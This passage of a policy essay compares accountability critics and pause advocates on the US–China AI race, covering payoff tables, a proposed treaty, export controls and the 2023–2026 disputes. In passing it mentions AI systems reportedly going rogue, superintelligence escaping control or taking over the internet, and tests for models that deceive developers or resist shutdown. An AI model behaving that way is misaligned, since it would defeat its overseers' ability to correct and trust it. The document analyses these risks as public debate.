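O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, points to laws and institutions as evidence for the distraction argument. President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned civil rights, labor and discrimination, but it placed its firmest duties on developers of the largest models. Britain set up a government body focused on extreme risks. American states provide better evidence than either, because they retreated on bias rules while adding rules on the most powerful models. The distraction argument predicts that pattern,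 though lobbying and the cost to business could also explain it.

Hanna and Bender go further and say promises of AGI helped motivate the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. They name no supporter who gave that reason, and in public, supporters talked mainly about the patchwork of state rules and about China.

The distraction argument depends partly on forecasts, though the critics often present it as independent of them. If AI will take over most research within two years, preparing for that isn't a distraction. A narrower point would still hold, that a future danger is no excuse for neglecting harm people suffer now. The progress of 2026 doesn't affect this point, because it doesn't undo the harm to someone whom biased software has turned down for a job.

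### The critics in late 2026

As AI improved, several critics focused on who should be held responsible for it. In an October interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), Gebru used the language of existential risk against the executives. She argued that the companies should face liability under existing law and are instead attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulators. That month, at a *New York Times* roundtable, Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute tried to move the discussion from abstract risk to harm the companies already do. Her colleague Boyan Milanov responded to reports of AI systems going rogue by blaming the companies for neglecting standard security. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argued that talk of apocalypse hides the harms of data centers and AI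 in war.

None of these charges depends on AI being weak. Milanov's is arguably more serious if AI is powerful, because a careless company would then do more damage.

Bender and Hanna have conceded less. In November, they attacked leading Democrats for drawing closer to the industry and to "AI safety" figures, whom they called grifters (Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast*, 2026).

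The critics have started to lose sympathizers because of that tone. Bregman (2026) writes in *Yes, you should panic about AI* that he used to nod along when people called AI a con or fancy autocomplete. He now thinks those people have been wrong for a decade, while a small group with much stranger predictions has been right. He is too sweeping, because he groups commentators who forecast the end of AI progress with those who called the products overhyped. A failed forecast about the next model doesn't refute a finding that hiring software discriminates. But many legislators will judge the critics as he did. Someone who has heard that AI is a con, and then reads that it has settled famous problems in mathematics, may stop listening before the critics get to discrimination in hiring.

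The critics can ask for regulation without taking that risk. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers of *The Nation*, a magazine of the American left, both to fear the technology and to regulate it aggressively.

### Who accepts the race

Prominent people hold every combination of views on whether AGI is near and whether to accept the race, so doubt about near-term AGI does not determine whether someone rejects the race.

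| | Accepts the race | Rejects the race |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects AGI soon** | Leopold Aschenbrenner, former OpenAI researcher: the United States and its allies must get to superintelligence first | Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI risk: nobody should build superintelligence now, because nobody could control it |
| **Doubts that AGI is near** | Sriram Krishnan, White House adviser: the United States wins if the world uses its technology | AI Now Institute: the race mainly serves the companies |

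Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He wanted the United States to get so far ahead that China would have to accept a deal that included limits on the technology's spread. Dario Amodei of Anthropic used to fit the same cell, since he wrote that democracies must have better models than China to prevail. But *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he called for companies and countries to cooperate to "pace" the frontier. He still wants to keep chips from China, so neither column describes him well any more.

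The critics want officials to doubt that AGI is imminent, but Krishnan has done so and still supports the race with China. He judges the race by market share, not by who reaches AGI first, so persuading him that AGI is fifty years away wouldn't change his case against burdensome rules.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't fit the table, because it leaves out how long AI takes to change society. With Bommasani, they have drawn a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the institutions that slow it down. Many AI executives share a corner with some of the industry's harshest opponents, since both groups expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the corner where people take both seriously, and they think too few people join them there.

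### The cover claim for someone who expects AGI soon

One common version of the critics' argument has four steps:

1. Companies cite China against rules of every kind, including rules on hiring and privacy.
2. Many of those rules barely slow the companies that train the best models.
3. AGI is not close, so a few months' lead is worth little.
4. China is therefore a poor reason to drop the rules.

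Someone who expects AGI by 2028 will reject the third step. The first two still hold because they concern lobbying and how particular laws work, and for many rules they are enough to support the argument. The harm a rule does to the country's position in the race is roughly the time it takes from frontier developers multiplied by the value of that time. Someone who expects AGI soon will value each month far more. But a yearly discrimination test for hiring software takes almost no time from anyone who trains a frontier model, so even on that view it would barely affect the race.

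A believer in near-term AGI could object that with such stakes even a tiny delay is intolerable. If a month's lead were worth $1 trillion, an hour would be worth about $1.4 billion, roughly ten times what the hiring test would cost a large state's employers and vendors each year under the high assumptions used earlier. So the believer can reasonably ask whether the delay is zero or just small. It is hard to see how the hiring test would cause even an hour's delay, but the believer would be right to oppose a version that made developers responsible for every employer's use of their models.

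To be consistent, people who count lost hours should also object when a developer uses scarce computing power to make videos for consumers, or when officials let advanced chips go to China. If they object only when a state wants to protect job applicants, they give the critics better evidence of bad faith than most of what is now on record.

Without doubt about near-term AGI, critics would find it harder to accuse companies of bad faith. An executive who expects AGI within two years has a strong reason to fear a Chinese lead, and she would warn about it even if she had no regulation to fight. The claims that companies use the China argument, and that it sometimes works, don't depend on whether AGI is near.

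AI Now warned that AGI, if anyone achieved it, would concentrate power further in the few companies that control the computing power and data. That risk is hypothetical to people who doubt AGI is near, but it gives those who expect it soon an urgent reason to want antitrust enforcement, liability and outside scrutiny. In their view, a company that cites China to avoid these measures is asking for trust when trusting it is most dangerous. O'Sullivan's complaint that the contest with China makes dangerous racing "seem patriotic rather than reckless" also has more force if the technology is as powerful as its builders say.

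The third step is needed only for rules that would actually slow frontier AI development, such as a long national freeze on data centers. Someone who thinks AGI is distant can easily accept losing two months, but someone who thinks it is near can't, unless they also believe that building it first would gain nothing because nobody could control it.

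## How pause advocates reject the race on different grounds

Pause advocates share many beliefs with the most committed racers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sorts experts by what they predict. Supporters of its "dominance doctrine" and its "extinction doctrine" both expect superintelligence soon and think it could overpower any army, but they disagree about whether its builders could control it. Someone who changes her mind on that one point goes from wanting to win the race to wanting to stop it, without changing her views about China.

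### A race that nobody wins

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts made an early version of the argument in *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022), a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She wrote that people who feared someone would build a machine able to seize the world could try to build a harmless one first, or try to stop anyone from building such a machine. She thought the second option at least deserved consideration.

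Three months later the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter that made the idea famous, described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could reliably control. It called for a six-month pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter doesn't mention China. It describes a race between companies, which is also how accountability critics see it.

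The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) gave two reasons not to worry about other countries: nobody "wins" by launching AI that may be uncontrollable, and six months was too short for others to catch up. The second reason was weak, because a six-month pause could have used up most of an American lead that has averaged seven months. Later writers have relied on the first reason.

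In a May 2023 essay for Time, Grace argued that one side in an ordinary arms race can at least get ahead and win, but in an AI race the winner may be the AI. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person sprints because he trusts himself to do it more carefully than someone else in the crowd, and the ice may then break under everyone.

Grace has since distinguished whether countries are racing from whether racing is in their interest, two questions that people often confuse. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can. The cities are racing, but whether racing is in their interest depends on what is inside the horses. Evidence that China is trying to build AGI therefore doesn't settle whether the United States should. The analogy doesn't show that the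 horses are full of soldiers, and Grace leaves that question open.

### Three dangers of racing

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung describe three dangers for a country that races: being overtaken, provoking a war and losing control of the technology.

The first is a weak reason not to race on its own, since a country that stands still can also be overtaken. It matters more if American racing would push China to start racing, a worry that Rendall and colleagues share with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

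The danger of war comes partly from haste and partly from uncertainty. Governments might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons to save time. They would also struggle to tell who was ahead, because AI capability is much harder to measure than a missile stockpile. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. The paper also gives reasons to doubt this. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither nuclear power would lightly attack the other over work that looked harmless. The danger would be greater if one country's AI were visibly improving itself, or if a race made the dispute over Taiwan worse.

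The third danger, which had no equivalent in past arms races, is that racing hinders alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Racing leaves less time for this work and draws money and staff away from it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

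One good reply from defenders of the race is that alignment researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing model development would also slow their research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that much of what would keep people safe is political, such as laws and agreements between governments, and that better models can't speed these up much. They add that a test for dangerous behavior is of little use if the race keeps the developer from stopping when a model fails it.

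Leopold Aschenbrenner replies that a country well ahead can spend part of its lead on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would let the United States build superintelligence without attacking, and that Washington would use the lead as he hopes. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares about alignment. That is a little harsh, since Trump's June order encouraged companies to give the government early access to new models, though encouraging early access is very different from being willing to stop.

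### When winning is worse than a mutual halt

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make their case with four payoff tables showing how much each combination of choices is worth to each country. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that racers have in mind. Each country does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the value of a race between the two countries because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone because a lead may not bring dominance. They raise the value of mutual restraint because countries that cooperate can also share work on safety. The result is a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating as long as it expects the other to. The numbers only give the ranking of the outcomes, which the two writers chose to fit their argument, so the tables make the reasoning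 clear but add no evidence.

The table below uses invented numbers to show how the answer depends on the chance of losing control. Suppose a halt by both countries is worth 60 to the United States. Building superintelligence first and controlling it is worth 100, China doing so is worth 0, and either country losing control is worth −100. If both race, each is equally likely to be first. For simplicity, the chance of losing control is the same whether one country races or both do.

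| Value to the United States | 10% chance of losing control | 30% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 60 | 60 |
| Only the United States races | 80 | 40 |
| Only China races | −10 | −30 |
| Both race | 35 | 5 |

For example, if only the United States races and the chance of losing control is 30 percent, it has a 70 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 30 percent chance of losing 100, for an average gain of 40.

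If the chance of losing control is 10 percent, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. At 30 percent, getting there first without any competition is worth 40, less than the 60 from a mutual halt. The two are equal at 20 percent. That threshold depends on how bad losing control would be, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that human extinction could be far worse than a rival's dominance. If losing control were worth −1,000 instead of −100, the threshold would fall to about 4 percent.

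But even if the chance of losing control is 30 percent, the United States does better to race if China is racing, because 5 is better than −30. The table therefore supports a halt by both countries, not by the United States alone. *Against racing to AGI* takes no position on what a country should do if its opponent is certain to race, because it holds that no opponent is certain to do so. To justify stopping alone, a pause advocate could argue that two racers are much more likely to lose control than one. If the second racer raised the chance from 30 to 60 percent, a race between both would be worth −40 to the United States, and it would do better not to race and accept −30.

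Nobody knows the real chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. In Grace's 2022 survey of more than 550 AI researchers, nearly half saw at least a 10 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad effects, as she reported in Time. That shows how worried researchers were, but it doesn't measure the danger, and Daniel Castro is right that such probabilities have no empirical basis. Neither do the other numbers needed to justify racing, such as how much harm a Chinese victory would do.

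### From an open letter to a treaty

Pause advocates have asked for more since the 2023 letter, which called for a pause of months. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and until the public strongly supports building it, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. Such a ban could last for decades. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. By late 2026 about 134,000 people had signed.

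The institute also commissioned a poll, in which 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported unregulated AI development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). That goes too far, because someone can want AI regulated and still want the United States to build superintelligence first.

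Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the danger of losing control, have drafted a treaty to put such a ban into effect. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would have four main parts:

- **Training limits.** Nobody could train a model using more than 10²⁴ operations, a trillion trillion calculations. The coalition would have to approve and monitor runs above a hundredth of that.
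- **Chip tracking.** Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them.
- **Research bans.** Governments would forbid research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to verify.
- **Enforcement.** Members would start with diplomacy and sanctions against violators and could go further if those failed.

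The research ban is the most unusual part. Each year, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third. After five years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would match a model that would take 243 times as much computing power to train today, so the limit would soon stop protecting anyone unless research slowed too.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create powers that governments could abuse. They estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Even a pause by both countries would last only a couple of years before someone elsewhere caught up, unless the two enforced it worldwide.

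Verification may be the hardest problem. Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would accept as much monitoring as a halt requires, and they expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. The treaty also works best if it takes effect before AI can do most AI research. After that, inspectors would need to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. AI already writes nearly all the code at many companies, so the treaty would be harder to enforce now than when it was drafted.

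No government has agreed to a halt. By September 2026, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two leaders have since agreed on a dialogue and "joint guardrails", which fall well short of a pause. In December, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would support a pause on frontier development if it was verifiable and included China, but warned against the United States stopping alone, as Betz reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026). His position matches the 30 percent column of the table, though his company would keep racing in the meantime.

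Distrust is an obstacle on the Chinese side too. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, experts told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both aimed to contain China. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) described Amodei's letter as an effort to protect the American lead. A state newspaper has reasons to say this, but such claims still matter because each side's choice in a stag hunt depends on what it expects the other to do.

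### Export controls and other pressure on China

Pause advocates differ over export controls. Scher and colleagues want controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, but mainly against countries outside their proposed treaty. China would be a founding member of the treaty and would help enforce the controls.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as refusing to slow yourself down and trying to slow your competitors. Export controls aimed at China before any treaty can be a way to slow a competitor. Rendall and colleagues treat Washington's repeated loosening of the controls as a sign that it has not raced consistently. They recommend sharing alignment research with rivals, as the United States once told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

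A pause advocate could defend the controls as a way to buy time and keep chips where inspectors can find them. But the controls could also convince Beijing that a halt is a trick, and encourage it to make chips that nobody else can track. They do the most good if China would race anyway, and the most harm if it was about to agree to stop.

In 2025, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who both warned Washington about China's progress in AI, joined Dan Hendrycks in proposing that countries deter each other from building superintelligence. Each country would threaten to sabotage any project that came close, with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles. *Against racing to AGI* calls this worth studying because it would slow everyone down. But one side could mistake an ordinary data center for a forbidden project and start a war, and better methods would eventually remove the need for large data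 centers, which are the easiest targets.

### Why accountability critics reject the table

Accountability critics would object to the payoff table whatever its numbers were, because it treats each country as one player with a single payoff. This leaves out disputes between companies and the people their products affect. In the table, a mutual halt is worth 60 to the United States whether or not landlords there use untested software to reject tenants.

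Four researchers, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, made a similar objection on March 31, 2023, in reply to the pause letter, which had cited their work. They called the race "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. On this view, debating only the speed of AI development wrongly accepts a direction that companies chose. The DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harm to the people and corporations that use automated systems, and calls for regulation to bring transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labor practices.

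Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute makes the same contest explicit in the institute's *Trump’s Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Is Already Stirring Debate*. She complains that companies are introducing AI in ways that push down wages and harm the environment, and she wants the public to have a say in whether AI is used and under what conditions. Most critics also doubt that AGI is near, so they would put the chance of losing control close to zero. Even if they accepted a high chance, they could still object that the table leaves out who makes the decision.

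Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found a similar gap in academic work. They examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, and few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of the largest technology companies. Their search ended in September 2024 and excluded the books, blogs and unpublished papers where much of this debate takes place. The gap may be smaller now, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* discusses how industry lobbying spreads the story of a race.

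Pause advocates can reply that a model built for one question doesn't have to cover every other. If people lost control of superintelligence, the rejected tenant and the landlord would both suffer. Grace's argument in Time is also closer to the critics' position than the table is. She wrote that for most people it may hardly matter whether Meta beats Microsoft, but that it could matter a great deal to those companies' researchers and investors. Each company can therefore have a reason to take a risk that is bad for the country as a whole.

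Because the critics reject the table, they don't say what the United States should do if China races anyway. They need an answer only for rules that would slow frontier development, such as a long national freeze on data centers.

### Five questions, two sets of answers

The table gives the typical view of each group. Some people hold views from both columns.

| | Accountability critics | Pause advocates |
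|---|---|---|
| **What is the danger?** | Harm that companies and governments do with AI now | Losing control of superintelligence |
| **Is the race real?** | Companies chose it for profit and exaggerate China's part | Companies are racing, and countries may follow, against their own interest |
| **Who is the opponent?** | Large technology companies and the officials who help them | The AI itself, and anyone who builds it too soon |
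| **What must China do?** | Nothing, for most rules | Join the halt and accept inspection |
| **What is the remedy?** | Antitrust, liability, labor rights and civil-rights enforcement | A treaty, verification and limits on training |

The groups often disagree about which dangers to prioritize. In 2024 civil society groups wrote to the federal agency that sets technical standards, which had opened an AI safety institute. They asked it not to let emerging concerns overshadow well-known harms, according to Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024). The Future of Life Institute had already said that discrimination, damage to workers and concentrated economic power also deserve attention. The two positions are compatible in principle, but an agency with a limited budget still has to decide what to test first.

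The groups also agree that nothing forces the United States to race, but proof that China was racing to superintelligence would affect them differently. It would hardly weaken the critics' case, because they could say that landlords should still test their software. It would be much worse for pause advocates, because the halt they want would be harder to get.

This makes pause advocates more vulnerable to the China race argument. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China, according to Qi. He would probably be right if the moratorium applied only to the United States, and Scher and colleagues accept this.

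The groups share more opponents than the table suggests. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter objected to leaving decisions about AI development to "unelected tech leaders", and Scher and colleagues fear that as few as one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. The groups also share some remedies. The letter asked for auditing and for liability when AI causes harm. Its critics agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. But the critics would want auditors to look for discrimination, while pause advocates would want them to test whether a model deceives its developers or resists being shut down.

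### If AI progress stalled

If technical limits kept AI at its present level for the next ten years, most pause advocates would be relieved, because they would have the time they have been asking for and the systems they fear most would not exist. They would still worry that a new method could restart progress without warning, and that nobody would have built the inspections needed to stop it. People could also keep misusing existing models for cyberattacks, and armies could still connect them to weapons.

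A pause in developing better models would do much less for accountability critics than for pause advocates. Existing software could go on wrongly rejecting job applicants, employers could still monitor workers, and the same few companies would still own most of the computing power. Companies that could no longer promise better models might even push harder to sell their existing ones to employers, landlords and police. Environmental groups might gain something if demand for giant data centers fell, although running existing models for more customers also takes electricity.

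The China race argument would probably survive a stall too, since officials who judge the race by market share would still want to win sales.

### If Washington and Beijing paused but left hiring software alone

Suppose the United States and China agreed to stop training more powerful models, let inspectors verify it, and did nothing about the AI already in use. Pause advocates would have most of what they want. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty to preserve existing uses of AI, partly because that makes it easier for governments to accept. Some pause advocates would still support rules against bias, but they wouldn't consider the pause a failure without such rules.

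The critics would consider the job unfinished. An applicant whom hiring software had wrongly rejected would be no better off.

A pause could strengthen the companies the critics distrust. If the treaty forbade new training runs above its limit but let companies keep selling larger models they had already trained, no newcomer could legally train a model of the same size. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would impose costs on industry, but some companies would bear more of those costs than others. Critics would have good reason to demand antitrust enforcement as part of the agreement.

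A pause would still give accountability critics one useful argument. Once the United States and China had verifiably stopped developing superintelligence, no company could claim that testing hiring software would let China reach it first. A company could still say that the test would make American firms lose customers, but it would have to explain which customers and why.

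## Where the two groups accuse each other and where they work together

Some accountability critics say that warnings about human extinction help drive the race that pause advocates want to stop. The quarrel began in late March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter.

### The quarrel of 2023

The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru and her co-authors, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, complained in a reply that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the letter's sensible proposals, Fox Business reported.

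In their statement, part of which Axbom (2023) reproduces, they argue that hype does harm because people who hear a system described as a mind trust its answers too readily. Those people also blame the system for what it does, when "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". So a letter about uncontrollable machines could shift blame away from companies even while asking them to stop.

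The criticism most relevant to the race came from Bender, who called the letter a "hot mess" and argued that talk of doom benefits AI companies by making them seem much more powerful than they are, according to Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*. Mitchell said that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's own supporters, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, which noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and that citing a paper doesn't claim its authors' support for everything else. Musk founded his own AI company that year, which made the suspicion reasonable but doesn't show what the other signatories wanted.

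Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* soon endorsed Gebru and Bender's statement and asked for regulation based on people's rights. Later in 2023 hundreds of industry leaders signed a one-sentence warning about "the risk of extinction from AI". Bender and Alex Hanna answered in *Scientific American* that the real threats were wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care.

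That October, in *AI Risks* on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders sorted the people in the debate into "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors". Only the warriors argued from competition with China. Schneier and Sanders mostly agreed with the reformers, but they thought a civilization could handle more than one problem at a time. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) likewise called the conflict between the two camps "apparent", but noted that the perception of a conflict still influences how people debate AI.

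### How a warning could feed the race

In *AI's False Gods*, the AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that the doomsayers were helping the warriors. Pieced together from two parts of the chapter, the charge has four steps:

1. Extinction warnings describe AI as all-powerful, although today's systems are flawed.
2. A technology that powerful seems worth having before anyone else does.
3. If it is also dangerous, the United States must keep it from China.
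4. Officials turn to the companies as the experts on this danger, and the companies gain a say in their own regulation.

The institute says people who fear extinction from AI have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. But it doesn't accuse them of planning this, and it introduces the arms race argument with the word "coincidentally". It compares the result to the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress something draws attention to it.

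The institute cites a single opinion article for the claim about the arms race and nothing for the claim that this thinking shaped export controls. The fourth step has more support. Most government work on AI safety was voluntary, and the British and American safety institutes developed some of their tests with companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic.

California's SB 1047 is a problem for that step. Worry about catastrophic harm from the largest models led to the bill, and most of the industry fought it hard. AI Now uses this to show that the companies' concern for safety was shallow, which is fair. But it also shows that people who warn of catastrophe and the companies they warn about can want opposite things.

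AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* argues that public discussion of AI risk is mostly about extinction or about bias as a technical problem, both often remote from people's material lives. This criticism applies to some researchers who test software for bias as well as to pause advocates.

### The chip controls as a test

Biden's export controls are the best test of the charge, because people who worried about catastrophe helped design them. Transformer, drawing on a Wired report, traces much of the work to officials who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then worked for Eric Schmidt's commission.

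Coefficient Giving, the AI safety funder that has funded that center and RAND, also helped fund the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks while Biden was president. Coefficient Giving had earlier given OpenAI $30 million, and its founder joined Anthropic's staff in 2025.

The effect of these people and this money is a matter of inference. Transformer writes that a cluster of funders, investors and research groups "appear to have shaped" the administration's thinking. That caution is right, because jobs and grants prove access but not that fear of extinction persuaded anyone to restrict chips.

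The officials in charge of the export controls gave other reasons. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. Alan Estevez, who ran the Commerce Department bureau responsible for the controls, said in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* that AI would drive the future of military operations. Both parties in Congress welcomed the controls and Republicans wanted more, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). In Transformer's view, concern about AGI was part of the motive from the start, but it also reports that the concern grew after ChatGPT's release, which came a month after the first controls. The government would probably have imposed some controls in 2022 even if no official had worried about extinction.

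A later rule, which extended the administration's limits on chip sales to much of the world in January 2025, fits the charge better. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), officials feared the spread of powerful AI and wanted the United States and its closest allies to keep physical control of the means to build the most capable systems. That reasoning is close to AI Now's second and third steps. But these officials were afraid of what other countries would do with AI, whereas someone who thinks nobody can control a system has as much reason to keep it from the United States as from China.

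The controls are fair evidence that belief in AI's enormous power contributed to the race, but weaker evidence that extinction warnings did, because officials could just as easily have picked up that belief from a company's sales pitch.

The charge fits Anthropic much better than it fits the government. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic, which became another competitor. In 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente strategy", crediting a RAND draft. Allied countries would build AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. They would then offer authoritarian governments a share of AI's benefits in return for becoming democracies. Governments that refused would face the allies' stronger military. Amodei had gone from fearing powerful AI to wanting his own side to have it first, much as AI Now describes.

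### The reply from the safety side

The basic reply is that misusing a warning doesn't make it false. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and hinting that Germany was interested. The letter was right about the bomb and helped start the American project, although Germany never came close to building a bomb. AI Now could cite the same letter, since it shows how a true warning can set off a race against a rival who is far behind.

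People who issue such warnings can guard against this by also opposing the race, and many do. Katja Grace and the Future of Life Institute have opposed it since before chip controls were widely known outside Washington. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They still worked for the companies that were racing, but their request is hard to read as an argument for going faster.

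The blogger Scott Alexander wrote the fullest recent defense, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no ties to a company, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. He also shows that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and worrying about an arms race between companies in 2017.

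That year Amodei hired a policy adviser at OpenAI, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI developers to avoid such a race. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account in which Hedley remembers that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise money and "How do we win?" In this case, at least, the people warning about AI and the people keenest to win were on opposite sides.

Alexander refutes the idea that extinction warnings began as a marketing plan, but he doesn't answer AI Now, which wrote about the warnings' effects. Amodei's record supports both, since he was sincere for more than a decade and still came to argue for an American lead. Critics who object when companies dismiss them by questioning their motives should also be slow to dismiss a forecast of extinction because of who profits from it.

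In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) describes people who worry about AI risk as well-meaning experts, but he fears that calling AI a scheming mind makes people trust brittle software in places where it will fail. He prefers to compare AI to the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose design got ahead of its safety and which led to important changes in how companies built cars. Parts of his argument have aged badly, such as his view that improvements in AI were often a matter of presentation, but the Corvair comparison doesn't depend on them, because powerful machines need safety rules too.

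### The exchanges of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He said that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Franzen reports that Amodei wrote days later, in his call to pace the frontier, that AI might be able to take over the entire internet in six to 12 months.

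Critics revived the charge from 2023. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the AI industry itself had imposed. Messer (2026), an AI enthusiast who promises the most magical age in human history instead, made nearly the same accusation in *The death of humanity*: "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something." If people who want to rein in the industry and people who want to celebrate it can both make the accusation, a legislator can't use it to decide which of them to believe.

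It also fits Coxon badly. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in Anthropic shares. He complained about how the companies behave, as accountability critics do. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* made better use of the moment, asking why ruthless private companies should have such power, whether or not AI causes extinction. Accountability critics can ask that without first winning an argument about superintelligence.

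In November, Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now made a more technical argument in Wired. According to the AI Now Institute, she separated real safety problems from extinction claims and pointed to the established field of risk assessment, which has its own standards and methods. Engineers in that field list the ways a particular system can fail, estimate how likely and how bad each failure is, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable before anyone relies on the system. A forecast that some future AI will kill everyone doesn't identify a particular system for them to examine.

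This gives pause advocates a reasonable demand to meet, but it may also help them. A regulator that applies such methods to a nuclear plant requires the operator to show that the plant is safe, rather than requiring critics to prove that it will melt down. Pause advocates want the same burden of proof for superintelligence, and no developer could meet it today. Khlaaf and a pause advocate could therefore disagree completely about extinction and still agree that a company shouldn't connect an untested model to a power grid.

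The People's AI Assembly on October 19 turned attention to ownership. Speakers included Mayor Zohran Mamdani, the former antitrust chief Lina Khan and the writers Naomi Klein, Karen Hao and Arundhati Roy. Klein said afterward that resistance to AI takes many forms but is "really a resistance to oligarch power", according to Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026). Brian Merchant, AI Now's journalist in residence, headlined his account "The big tech defectors you're not hearing about". The headline came six weeks after Coxon's resignation and sounds like a complaint about which defectors the press listens to.

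### Joint campaigns

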